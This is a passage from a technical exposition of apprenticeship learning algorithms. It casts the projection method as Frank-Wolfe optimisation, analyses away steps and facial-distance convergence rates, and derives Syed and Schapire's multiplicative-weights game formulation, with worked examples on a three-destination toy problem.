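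| Style | Collisions | Learned policy's main position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | right lane, 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.05 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | right lane, 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.19 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | right lane, 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.05 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | off-road right, 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.04 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | middle lane, 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.01 |

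Four of the five matches are close, and the exception is the nasty style. This may be partly because Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection, which yields one policy from the list. That policy is a corner of the polytope if the planner returns deterministic policies. The nasty demonstrator split the time almost equally between the middle and right lanes, and no single policy on the list may have had that split. A mixture could have come closer, though each run would then have followed just one of its policies. The middle-lane style requires the same simple behavior throughout, and a single policy reproduced it almost perfectly.

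The demonstrator's shares for the right lane and the right verge are 0.7058 and 0.2908 in one of the two right-lane styles and exactly the reverse in the other. Two separate drives would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The learned policies' figures are not reversed in this way.

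## The projection method as Frank-Wolfe optimisation, and a faster variant

In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for minimising quadratic functions over polytopes. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is this algorithm, applied to the squared distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. The equivalence is useful because optimisation researchers know when Frank-Wolfe slows down and how to change it to prevent that.

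### Frank-Wolfe on the feature expectations polytope

Suppose we want to minimise a smooth convex function $h$ over a polytope $K$. Ordinary gradient descent steps against the gradient $\nabla h(x)$ and, if the step leaves $K$, projects back to the nearest point of $K$. When $K$ is the feature expectations polytope, finding that nearest point is the problem we set out to solve, and $K$ has too many corners to list (up to about $10^{15}$ even for a 5 by 5 grid with four actions).

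Frank-Wolfe never projects onto $K$. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point $x$.
2. Find the corner $y$ of $K$ for which $\nabla h(x) \cdot y$ is smallest.
3. Move part of the way there, to $x + \alpha(y - x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The new point is a mixture of two points of $K$, so it stays in $K$. The second step replaces $h$ with a linear function, which always has a minimum at a corner. The method therefore suits problems in which finding the best corner is much easier than projecting. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro, 2021) explains that finding the best corner in road-traffic models amounts to finding shortest paths. In an MDP, finding the best corner amounts to planning.

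To see why, take $h(x) = \tfrac12\|x - \mu_E\|_2^2$, whose gradient is $x - \mu_E$. Minimising $(x - \mu_E)\cdot y$ over $y$ is the same as maximising $(\mu_E - x)\cdot y$. Since $y$ is the feature expectations of some policy, this means finding an optimal policy under the weights $w = \mu_E - x$. The projection method uses these same weights, with its running point $\bar\mu$ as $x$.

The step size matches too. With $e = \mu_E - x$ and $p = y - x$, as before,

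$$h(x + \alpha p) = h(x) - \alpha\, e \cdot p + \tfrac12 \alpha^2 \|p\|_2^2,$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = e \cdot p / \|p\|_2^2$, the projection method's formula. Optimisers call this choice a line search. (Zahavy and colleagues enjoy the irony that the "projection method" belongs to the family known as projection-free. It does project, but only onto a line.)

Frank-Wolfe also works with step sizes fixed in advance, such as $\alpha_t = 2/(t+1)$ in round $t$, and the standard guarantee is the same. With Expert 1 this schedule begins well. The first step has $\alpha = 1$, so it moves from C to A and leaves no probability on C. The third step reaches $(0.667, 0.333)$, only 0.047 from the expert, but the fourth overshoots to $(0.8, 0.2)$, at distance 0.141. This happens because the step size doesn't depend on how close the learner already is. Zahavy and colleagues prefer the line search,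 which usually works better in practice.

### The bound without the logarithm

The standard theorem says that after $t$ rounds, Frank-Wolfe's value of $h$ exceeds the minimum by at most $2\beta\,\mathrm{diam}(K)^2/(t+1)$. Here $\mathrm{diam}(K)$ is the largest distance between two points of $K$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. For the squared distance $\beta = 1$, and the diameter is at most $\sqrt{k}H$. If some policy achieves $\mu_E$, the minimum is zero, so the squared distance after $t$ rounds is at most $4kH^2/(t+1)$. A distance of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes

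$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

rounds. This is Abbeel and Ng's bound without its logarithm.

We can also get there without any optimisation theory, because the lemma behind Abbeel and Ng's own bound is already strong enough. It says that a round which starts at distance $D$ from the expert ends at a distance $D'$ with $D'/D \le \sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2D^2}$. Square both sides and turn them upside down:

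$$\frac{1}{D'^2} \ge \frac{1}{D^2} + \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{k}.$$

So $1/D^2$ grows by at least $(1-\gamma)^2/k$ in every round. After $n$ rounds it is at least $n(1-\gamma)^2/k$, and the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ once $n \ge k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. This bound is a factor of four better than the general theorem's. The logarithm came from treating every round as if it started at distance $\varepsilon$, but rounds that start further away remove a larger fraction of the distance.

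For the triangle with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the guarantee drops from about 2,100 planning steps to 356. The actual run needed three.

### Why progress slows near a face

Progress slows if we let that run continue. The distance to Expert 1 is 0.088 after ten planning steps and about 0.03 after a hundred, and it takes nearly 900 to reach 0.01. Each further halving of the distance takes about four times as many steps, matching the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the bound, although the constant is far smaller than the guaranteed one.

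Expert 1 lies on the slanted side of the triangle, and the running point approaches it from inside the triangle. Planning alternates between A and B, and a move towards either one runs almost parallel to the slanted side, so it hardly brings the running point closer to that side. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) describes this zig-zagging for polytopes in general. The proof of the lemma guarantees only that a round removes a fraction $D^2/\|p\|_2^2$ of the squared distance, and this fraction shrinks as $D$ shrinks.

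This problem doesn't arise when the expert is strictly inside the polytope. If a ball of radius $r$ around $\mu_E$ fits inside, some policy achieves feature expectations that lie $r$ beyond the expert in the direction of $e$, so the planning step finds a policy with $e \cdot p \ge D^2 + rD$. Each round then removes at least a fraction $r^2/\|p\|_2^2$ of the squared distance, however small $D$ gets. For Expert 2, who is 0.14 from the nearest edge of a triangle with diameter $\sqrt2$, this fraction is at least 1%.

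An optimal expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ are never inside the achievable set, unless every policy earns the same reward. If $\mu_E$ had room around it on all sides, a small move in the direction of the true weights would earn more, and the expert would not be optimal. Expert 1 is optimal when both features are equally valuable, so it lies on the side where all policies share the highest value. Expert 2 can be beaten under every nonzero reward, so it lies inside. Plain Frank-Wolfe's fast guarantee therefore applies to experts like Expert 2, which are the least worth imitating, and not to optimal ones.

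Estimating the expert's feature expectations from samples doesn't help. If the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ falls outside the polytope, the learner's target becomes the nearest achievable point, which is again on the boundary. Zahavy and colleagues consider moving the target inwards by mixing the expert's feature expectations with those of a random policy. They give up the idea because samples alone aren't enough to determine how far outside the polytope the estimate lies, or in which direction.

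### Away steps

After two planning steps with Expert 1, the mixture has 24% of its probability on C, 56% on A and 20% on B. The obvious improvement is to reduce C's share directly with an away step, which Wolfe proposed in 1970.

The learner keeps a list of the policies in its mixture, with their probabilities. In each round it finds a best policy $\pi$ for the weights $e = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, as usual, and the policy $z$ on its list that does worst under those weights. It can then move $\bar\mu$ towards $\mu(\pi)$, in the direction $\mu(\pi) - \bar\mu$, or away from $\mu(z)$, in the direction $\bar\mu - \mu(z)$. It takes the direction $d$ with the larger $e \cdot d$ and chooses the step size $\alpha$ by line search. Finding $z$ takes only one dot product of short vectors per listed policy. The learner still has to plan in every round, even if it then takes an away step, because it needs $\pi$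 to compare the two moves.

At $(0.559, 0.201)$ the weights are $(0.141, 0.099)$. Moving towards A has $e \cdot d = 0.042$, and moving away from C has $e \cdot d = 0.099$, so the learner moves away from C. As C is at the origin, the away direction is $(0.559, 0.201)$ itself, and the line search gives

$$\alpha = \frac{0.0987}{0.559^2 + 0.201^2} \approx 0.279.$$

The running point moves to $1.279 \times (0.559, 0.201) \approx (0.715, 0.258)$, at distance 0.045 from the expert. The ordinary step would have left it at a distance of 0.148.

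| Planning steps | Distance, plain | Probability of C, plain | Move with away steps allowed | Distance | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 24% | towards B | 0.172 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 20% | away from C | 0.045 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.131 | 18% | towards B | 0.018 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.120 | 16% | away from C | 0.007 | 0.4% |

An away step multiplies every probability on the list by $1 + \alpha$ and then subtracts $\alpha$ from that of $z$, so the new probability of $z$ is $(1+\alpha)\lambda_z - \alpha$, where $\lambda_z$ is the old one. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi give this update, but the pseudocode of Zahavy and colleagues has $(1-\alpha)\lambda_z - \alpha$, which looks like a sign error. In this example, that formula would give C a probability of $-11\%$, whereas the correct one gives 2.7% and the three probabilities still sum to 1.

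The step also needs a maximum length, $\lambda_z/(1-\lambda_z)$, at which the probability of $z$ reaches zero. If the line search gives a longer step, the learner stops at the maximum and deletes $z$ from the list, which is called a drop step. The triangle run has no drop steps. In the third round the maximum was 0.315, and going that far would have removed C but ended at $(0.735, 0.265)$, slightly further from the expert.

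A related method, the pairwise step, moves probability directly from $z$ to $\pi$ without changing the probabilities of the other policies. Starting from C, two pairwise steps can shift 70% to A and then 30% to B, which matches Expert 1 exactly. (In the second step A and C tie for worst, and C has to be chosen.) Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi report that pairwise steps often outperform away steps in practice, but their bound for pairwise steps involves the factorial of the number of corners, so it gives no useful guarantee with $10^{15}$ corners.

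### The linear rate

With away steps, the method converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks on average by at least a constant factor per round. The number of rounds needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ then grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Zahavy and colleagues took this result from the optimisation literature and argue that Syed and Schapire's game-based methods cannot match this rate.

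The constant depends on the shape of the polytope through its facial distance. This is the smallest distance between any face of $K$ (a corner, an edge and so on, but not $K$ itself) and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. We write it $C_K$ to distinguish it from the state C. In the triangle, corners A and B are each at distance 1 from their opposite edges, and C is about 0.707 from the slanted side. The edges give the same three distances, so $C_K \approx 0.707$.

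Here is why it matters, in the case where some policy achieves $\mu_E$. The two candidate directions add up to $\mu(\pi) - \mu(z)$, and the learner takes the better one, so $e \cdot d$ is at least half of $e \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu(z))$. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved that this last product is at least $C_K D$. (They use a more complicated quantity, the pyramidal width, which Peña and Rodríguez (2015), in *Polytope conditioning and linear convergence of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, showed to be the same as the facial distance.) A full line search lowers the squared distance by $(e\cdot d)^2/\|d\|_2^2$, so

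$$\frac{D'^2}{D^2} \le 1 - \frac{(e \cdot d)^2}{D^2\|d\|_2^2} \le 1 - \frac{C_K^2}{4\,\mathrm{diam}(K)^2}.$$

The plain method's fraction had $D^2$ on top, and it dwindled as the learner improved. This one has $C_K^2$, which stays put.

A drop step cuts the line search short, so the inequality fails for it. But the learner can only drop a policy that it added earlier, so at most half of all rounds are drop steps. Allowing for them halves the exponent, and the squared distance after $t$ rounds is at most its starting value times $e^{-\rho t}$ (with $e$ the base of natural logarithms here), where

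$$\rho = \frac{C_K^2}{8\,\mathrm{diam}(K)^2} \ge \frac{(1-\gamma)^2\, C_K^2}{8k}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues state the rate with the right-hand expression, which replaces the true diameter with its upper bound $\sqrt{k}H$.

For the triangle the true diameter is $\sqrt2$ and $\rho \approx 0.031$, while the right-hand expression gives only 0.008. Even the larger value guarantees only a 3% fall in the squared distance per round, whereas the run in the table cut it by 93% in the third round. At modest accuracy the linear guarantee has no clear advantage over the plain bound. To bring the distance from 0.762 to 0.15, it gives a limit of 104 rounds with $\rho = 0.031$ and 416 with $\rho = 0.008$, compared with 356 for the plain bound. The advantage is large when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the two linear guarantees are about 425 and 1,700 rounds, and the plain one is eight million.

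A learner may not always need such accuracy. The estimate $\hat\mu_E$ has its own error, and matching the estimate much more closely than that error is wasted effort. Reducing the error takes more demonstrations from the expert, and a faster optimiser doesn't change how many are needed.

Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi's theorem also covers the max-margin method, which is what optimisers call fully corrective Frank-Wolfe because it works from the nearest point in the whole hull of stored policies. It has no drop steps, so its exponent is twice as large. The more laborious of Abbeel and Ng's two original methods therefore converges linearly, although this gave it no advantage in their gridworld experiment.

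### How small can the facial distance be?

The rate depends on $C_K$, which nobody has bounded from below in terms of an MDP's parameters. Zahavy and colleagues name this as an open direction. An almost redundant policy can greatly weaken the guarantee without changing the algorithm's progress. Suppose we add a fourth destination to the triangle, with features $(0.51, 0.51)$, just beyond the middle of the slanted side. The new corner is 0.014 from the hull of the other three, so $\rho$ falls from 0.031 to about 0.00001. Yet the five rounds in the table would reach exactly the same distances as before.

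Research on facial distance picked up in 2026, and part of it limits what the linear rate can ever offer. Peña and Wirth (2026), in *Calculus of the Facial Distance*, conjectured that the ratio of facial distance to diameter is at most a constant divided by the square root of the dimension. Deza, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Distance and Diameter*, proved it, with the exact bound

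$$\frac{C_K}{\mathrm{diam}(K)} \le \sqrt{\frac{d+1}{2\lfloor (d+1)^2/4\rfloor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

for a polytope of dimension $d$. Only the regular simplex, the polytope whose corners are all equally far apart, attains it.

Substituting this into $\rho$ gives a value of about $1/(4d)$ at best. Abbeel and Ng's 64 block features always sum to 1, so their polytope has at most 63 dimensions. If it has all 63, $\rho$ is at most $1/256$, and the theorem cannot guarantee that the distance halves in fewer than 355 planning steps. The guarantee is much weaker for less favourable shapes. If a learner could switch each of 64 features on or off independently, the polytope would be a cube, whose facial distance is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times its side. The theorem would then guarantee halving the distance only after about 45,000 steps.

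Lower bounds on the facial distance are harder to find. Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023), in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, show that if a polytope consists of the non-negative solutions to a set of linear equations in $n$ unknowns, its facial distance is at least the smallest nonzero coordinate of any corner, divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The occupancy measures of an MDP form such a polytope, with $n = |S||A|$. If the learner starts in every state with probability at least $q$, then every deterministic policy has an occupancy of at least $q$ for the action it takes in each state, so the facial distance is at least $q/\sqrt{|S||A|}$. For a 5 by 5 grid with four actions and a uniform start, this bound is 0.004.

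This bound does not carry over to feature expectations, which compress $|S||A|$ numbers into $k$. Peña and Wirth have a rule for how a linear map changes the facial distance, but its lower bound needs an invertible map. For example, the fourth destination's occupancy measure is well separated from those of the other three, but after compression its features are not well separated from theirs.

Adding a corner to a polytope can increase its facial distance, even if the old corners remain corners. Zhao (2026), in *Pyramidal Width Can Increase Under Vertex Insertion*, gives a three-dimensional example in which one extra corner raises it by about 41%. This refutes a 2015 conjecture by Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, which would have let us get a lower bound on a polytope's facial distance from a simpler polytope with more corners.

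Related work on MDPs has mostly used the equivalence but not the away steps. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats apprenticeship learning as one case of minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure. Another case is pure exploration, where the aim is to visit states as evenly as possible. In each case, the algorithm repeatedly computes a gradient and plans with it as the reward. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) applies Frank-Wolfe to controlling large populations and proves the ordinary $1/t$ rate.

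### When no policy matches the estimate

The linear-rate theorem guarantees that $h(x_t) - h(x^*)$ shrinks towards zero, where $x^*$ is the best point in the polytope. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2013) state it this way in *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms*, the source that Zahavy and colleagues cite. Zahavy and colleagues instead state that $h(x_t)$ itself shrinks towards zero, which is true only if some policy achieves the target. With the faulty recorder's estimate of $(1.2, 0.1)$, the best point is A, where $h = 0.025$, so no algorithm can reduce $h$ below that value.

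The optimisation view also supplies the stopping rule that the projection method lacked. After the planning step, the learner can compute the gap

$$g = (\hat\mu_E - \bar\mu) \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \bar\mu),$$

which says how much better the new policy is than the current mixture under the current weights. Convexity guarantees that $h(\bar\mu) - h(x^*) \le g$, and for this $h$ the left-hand side is at least $\tfrac12\|\bar\mu - x^*\|_2^2$. A learner that stops when $g \le \varepsilon^2/2$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable point, wherever the estimate lies. In the recorder example the gap at A is zero, so the learner stops there.

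### Noisy feature expectations

Zahavy and colleagues propose a stochastic Frank-Wolfe method, based on work by Hazan and Luo, for a learner that has to estimate its own feature expectations by running policies in a simulator. In round $t$, the method uses a preset step size of $2/(t+1)$ and replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from $m_t$ new trajectories.

The batches have to grow. An average over $m_t$ trajectories has an error of about $G/\sqrt{m_t}$, where $G$ bounds the length of the gradient, and this error can mislead the planning step by up to $\mathrm{diam}(K)$ times as much. To do no harm, that must stay below the progress that the theorem expects in round $t$, which is of order $\beta\,\mathrm{diam}(K)^2/(t+1)$. Solving for $m_t$ gives

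$$m_t = \left(\frac{G(t+1)}{\beta\,\mathrm{diam}(K)}\right)^2.$$

The paper has $\mathrm{diam}(K)^2$ in the denominator, inside the bracket. That can't be right, because rescaling all the features would then change the number of trajectories without changing the problem.

If we take $G$ equal to the diameter, round $t$ needs $(t+1)^2$ trajectories and $T$ rounds need about $T^3/3$. Fifty rounds need about 45,500, which is manageable. But $T$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, and halving the error takes 64 times as many trajectories. Hazan and Luo also give versions that need fewer trajectories, but these require an exact gradient every few rounds, which a learner with only a simulator cannot compute.

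### Two experiments

Zahavy and colleagues compared the plain method with the away-step version in two simulated tasks, averaging over 10 runs of each. Both versions estimated feature expectations from a fixed number of trajectories, not the growing batches of the stochastic method. Both used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, for planning.

The first task was a 5 by 5 grid in which one square had a positive reward and the others had zero or negative rewards. The learner returned to the start whenever it reached the positive square. Each method ran for 100 iterations and used 300 trajectories of 50 steps to evaluate each policy. The second task was the driving experiment from earlier, set on a three-lane highway with one slower car that reappeared in a random lane whenever it left the screen. The reward depended on speed, collisions and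 driving off the road, and each trajectory lasted 40 steps.

In both tasks, the away-step version was clearly closer to the expert at the same iteration. The paper plots the distances on a logarithmic scale but gives no final figures. It also reports that the advantage widened with more trajectories and more Q-learning, as the experiments came closer to the exact planning and evaluation that the theorem assumes. This fits the theory, since sampling noise hides the differences at small distances that away steps are meant to produce. The benefit is therefore likely to be smallest where simulation takes a lot of computation and the learner has only rough estimates.

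## Multiplicative weights: apprenticeship as a game against the unknown reward

Away steps help a learner match the expert's feature expectations sooner, but matching them may not be desirable. For example, a learner that matches Expert 2 exactly wastes one run in five on C. In 2007 Syed and Schapire proposed a different target for cases where the designer can say whether each feature is good or bad. Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), looks for the policy that beats the expert by the largest margin under the least favourable reward consistent with those judgements.

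### The game and its value

The designer first writes every feature so that more of it is better. A feature that counts crashes, for example, gets a minus sign. Features may now lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, while the unknown weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all such weights. The quantity of interest is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w \in \Delta}\; w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E),$$

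where $\psi$ runs over all mixed policies. This describes a game between two players. One picks a policy, the other picks the weights, and the score is the policy's margin over the expert. The first player wants a high score and the second a low one, so the game is zero-sum.

A weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term, so the second player cannot do better than putting all the weight on the feature where the policy's margin is smallest. This gives the simpler form that Syed and colleagues use, in which $v^*$ is the largest margin a policy can achieve on every feature at once.

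We can write the game as a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. Each entry is the policy's margin over the expert on that feature. For Expert 2, at $(0.5, 0.3)$, only three columns differ:

| | Go to A | Go to B | Go to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

If the learner goes to A with probability $p$ and otherwise to B, its margins are $p - 0.5$ and $0.7 - p$. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 0.6$, where both are 0.1. Going to C some of the time reduces the sum of the two margins below 0.2, so the smaller one would be less than 0.1. Hence $v^* = 0.1$.

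In this formula the policy comes first and the weights respond to it, which looks like a disadvantage for the learner. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference in a zero-sum game with mixed strategies:

$$v^* = \min_{w \in \Delta}\;\max_{\psi}\; w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E).$$

For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the expert's shortfall from an optimal policy, so $v^*$ is the expert's smallest shortfall over all allowed rewards. It cannot be negative, because every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, which does at least as well as the expert. It is zero exactly when some allowed reward makes the expert optimal. Expert 1 is optimal when the two features are equally valuable, so its game value is zero. Expert 2 comes closest to optimal under the same weights, but it earns 0.4 when 0.5 is available, so its game value is 0.1.

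Syed and colleagues describe $v^*$ as "a kind of insurance against bad experts". A learner that achieves $v^*$ does as well as a good expert and better than a poor one, without being told which kind it has watched.

### The algorithm

A linear program can solve a small matrix game, but this matrix has as many columns as there are deterministic policies. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a method that needs only the best column for given weights and that column's entries, rather than the whole matrix. Here, finding the best column is a planning step, and finding its entries means computing one policy's feature expectations. MWAL therefore does the same heavy computation per round as the projection method.

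1. Give each of the $k$ features a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get $w_t$, and find a best policy $\pi_t$ for the reward $w_t \cdot \phi(s)$.
3. Compute its feature expectations $\mu_t$, and from them a rescaled margin for each feature $i$:
$$\ell_t(i) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,(\mu_t(i) - \mu_E(i)) + 2}{4}.$$
4. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{\ell_t(i)}$, where $\beta = 1/(1 + \sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, and go back to step 2.
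5. After $T$ rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each $\pi_t$ probability $1/T$.

The rescaling only puts every $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, as the analysis requires. The added constant affects all features alike and disappears when the weights are divided by their sum, so the rule amounts to

$$w_{t+1}(i) \propto \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} (\mu_s(i) - \mu_E(i))\Big), \qquad \eta = \tfrac14 (1-\gamma)\ln(1/\beta).$$

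The algorithm shifts weight from features on which the policies so far beat the expert to features on which they fall short, and the next planning step then favours those features.

### The game against Expert 2

Take $\eta = 0.5$ and start from equal weights. A and B tie in the first round, and we let the planner pick A.

| Round | Weights | Best policy | Margin under these weights | Cumulative margin per feature |
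|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | A | 0.100 | (0.5, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60) | B | 0.218 | (0.0, 0.4) |
| 3 | (0.55, 0.45) | A | 0.140 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.55) | B | 0.160 | (0.0, 0.8) |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.40) | A | 0.179 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The equal mixture of these five policies goes to A in 60% of runs and to B in 40%. Its feature expectations are $(0.6, 0.4)$, which exceed Expert 2's by 0.1 in each coordinate. Since the weights sum to 1, the learner earns exactly 0.1 more than Expert 2 under every allowed reward.

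The published formula would make $\eta$ about 0.05 for a run of five rounds, but the step size does not affect the choices on the triangle. The planner always goes to the destination with the larger weight, which belongs to the feature with the smaller cumulative margin. After round 5 the cumulative margins are equal, so the cycle starts again. Stopping mid-cycle gives a worse mixture. After six rounds, it has 67% on A, and the smaller of its two margins is only 0.033.

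Unlike the projection method's mixture, this one never contains C, because every policy in it was best for some allowed reward. Its guarantee is also stronger than the one the learner would get by deleting C from the expert's mixture and keeping A and B in the same proportions. That would give 62.5% A and 37.5% B, with margins of only 0.125 and 0.075.

### Deriving the bound

The proof views the weights as a player who suffers a loss of $w_t \cdot \ell_t$ in round $t$. This player's regret is the average loss over $T$ rounds minus the average loss of the best single feature in hindsight. Freund and Schapire bound it by following the total weight $W_t = \sum_i W_t(i)$, where $W_t(i)$ is the weight of feature $i$ before division. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the curve $\beta^x$ lies below the straight line $1 - (1-\beta)x$, so

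$$W_{t+1} = \sum_{i} W_t(i)\,\beta^{\ell_t(i)} \le W_t\,\big(1 - (1-\beta)\,w_t \cdot \ell_t\big) \le W_t\, e^{-(1-\beta)\,w_t \cdot \ell_t}.$$

The total starts at $k$, and after $T$ rounds it is still at least the weight of any single feature $i$, which is $\beta$ to the power $\sum_t \ell_t(i)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\sum_{t} w_t \cdot \ell_t \le \frac{\ln(1/\beta)\sum_t \ell_t(i) + \ln k}{1-\beta}.$$

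With the chosen $\beta$, the average loss exceeds that of the best single feature by at most

$$\delta_T = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}} + \frac{\ln k}{T}.$$

To turn this into a statement about policies, undo the rescaling, which multiplies differences by $4H$. The planning step supplies the other half of the argument. In each round $\pi_t$ is optimal for $w_t$, so its margin under $w_t$ is the expert's shortfall under those weights, and that is never below $v^*$. (In the table, the fourth column never falls below 0.1.) Writing $\bar\mu$ for the feature expectations of the final mixture,

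$$v^* \le \frac1T\sum_{t} w_t \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_E) \le \min_i\,(\bar\mu(i) - \mu_E(i)) + 4H\delta_T.$$

The mixture's worst margin is therefore within $4H\delta_T$ of the best possible one. Freund and Schapire point out that this kind of argument also proves the minimax theorem, since the error goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The two ends of the chain bound $v^*$ after each round. The mixture's worst margin is a lower bound, and the smallest margin in any round so far is an upper bound. Against Expert 2, both equal 0.1 after five rounds, so the learner could stop there, knowing that no policy guarantees a larger margin. MWAL as published instead fixes the number of rounds $T$ in advance.

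### The theorem and its error terms

Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for approximations throughout. With probability at least $1-\delta$, MWAL's mixed policy satisfies

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon \qquad \text{if} \qquad T \ge \frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}$$

and there are enough demonstrations, a number that also grows only with $\ln k$. Here

$$\varepsilon' \le \tfrac13\Big(\varepsilon - \big(2\varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_H + 2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)\big)\Big).$$

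The terms in the inner bracket are errors that extra rounds cannot remove:

- $\varepsilon_P$ is how far each planned policy may fall short of optimal for the current weights.
- $\varepsilon_F$ is the error in computing a planned policy's feature expectations. It counts twice, once when the proof replaces true values by estimates and once when it goes back.
- $\varepsilon_H$ comes from cutting off the recordings, and counts twice for the same reason.
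- $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest gap, in any state, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features.

If these errors add up to $\varepsilon$ or more, no number of rounds is enough. Otherwise, the rest of $\varepsilon$ is divided by three because one third covers the regret and two thirds cover the sampling error in $\hat\mu_E$.

Planning errors do less harm here than in the projection method, because MWAL's weights always sum to 1 instead of shrinking. A planning error of $\varepsilon_P$ therefore worsens the result by only $\varepsilon_P$.

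The constant $9/2$ looks too small. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) gives a full proof, but when it converts rescaled margins back to real ones, it multiplies the regret by $H$ instead of $4H$. Restoring the 4 multiplies the required number of rounds by 16, so the constant becomes 72. The dependence on $k$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon'$ does not change. For the triangle with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and no other errors, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.05, so the published constant gives about 5,000 rounds and the corrected one about 80,000, though the run above needed five.

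The learner returns a plain average, so it doesn't need to search for the final mixture. As with the earlier methods, at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee alone, but the learner has no way to identify it. Syed also shows that MWAL's last policy is eventually good enough by itself if its final margins differ from feature to feature. Against Expert 2 both margins are 0.1, so the result doesn't apply, and the last policy keeps switching between A and B.

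Later work has reused the scheme. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) applies the same game formulation to the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps weights over many reward functions and increases the weight on those whose values it has estimated least precisely.

### What knowing the signs buys

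The earlier methods could guarantee nothing better than matching the expert, because the true weights could point in any direction. If the learner's feature expectations differed from $\mu_E$ at all, the learner would do worse than the expert under some allowed reward. Restricting the weights to non-negative values rules out many of those rewards, so the learner can safely depart from $\mu_E$ by increasing every feature expectation.

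We can check this by removing the knowledge. Syed and Schapire replace the features $\phi$ with the list $(\phi, -\phi, 0)$. Putting weight on $-\phi_i$ has the same effect as a negative weight on $\phi_i$, and the zero lets the remaining weights sum to less than 1, so the new game allows every reward that Abbeel and Ng allowed. If a policy's margin on $\phi_i$ is $d$, its margin on $-\phi_i$ is $-d$, and one of the two is negative unless $d = 0$. Since the game value $v^*$ is never negative, an optimal policy must have $d = 0$ for every feature, which makes $v^*$ zero. MWAL now matches the expert's feature expectations, so against Expert 2 it must again go to C in 20% of runs.

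The extra features add little computation, because the number of rounds depends on $\ln k$. Going from 64 features to 129 raises it by 17%. A designer can also add negatives for only the doubtful features, and even one known sign may be enough. Suppose we are sure that the first feature is good but unsure about the second. With the list $(\phi_1, \phi_2, -\phi_2)$, the learner must go to B in 30% of runs, as Expert 2 does. But the weight on $\phi_1$ never reaches zero, so the planner always ranks A above C. The mixture therefore approaches 70% A and 30% B, with no C.

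Knowing more about the weights can raise the learner's guaranteed margin further. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) replaces $\Delta$ with any set of weights consistent with what the learner knows. For example, if the learner knows that the first feature matters at least twice as much as the second, then after watching Expert 2 it should always go to A. Its guaranteed margin rises from 0.1 to 0.23, with the worst case at weights $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$.

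Some arbitrariness remains even when the signs are known, because the game compares margins on different features and so depends on their units. Syed asks whether a learned driver would go faster if the speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that rescaling can change the optimal strategy. If we halve the first feature on the triangle, Expert 2 moves to $(0.25, 0.3)$ and the best mixture goes to A in 63% of runs instead of 60%. Exact feature matching doesn't depend on units, since equal totals stay equal in any units.

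### Playing without an expert

Setting $\mu_E = 0$ turns the game into a search for the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\min_{w \in \Delta}\; w \cdot \mu(\psi).$$

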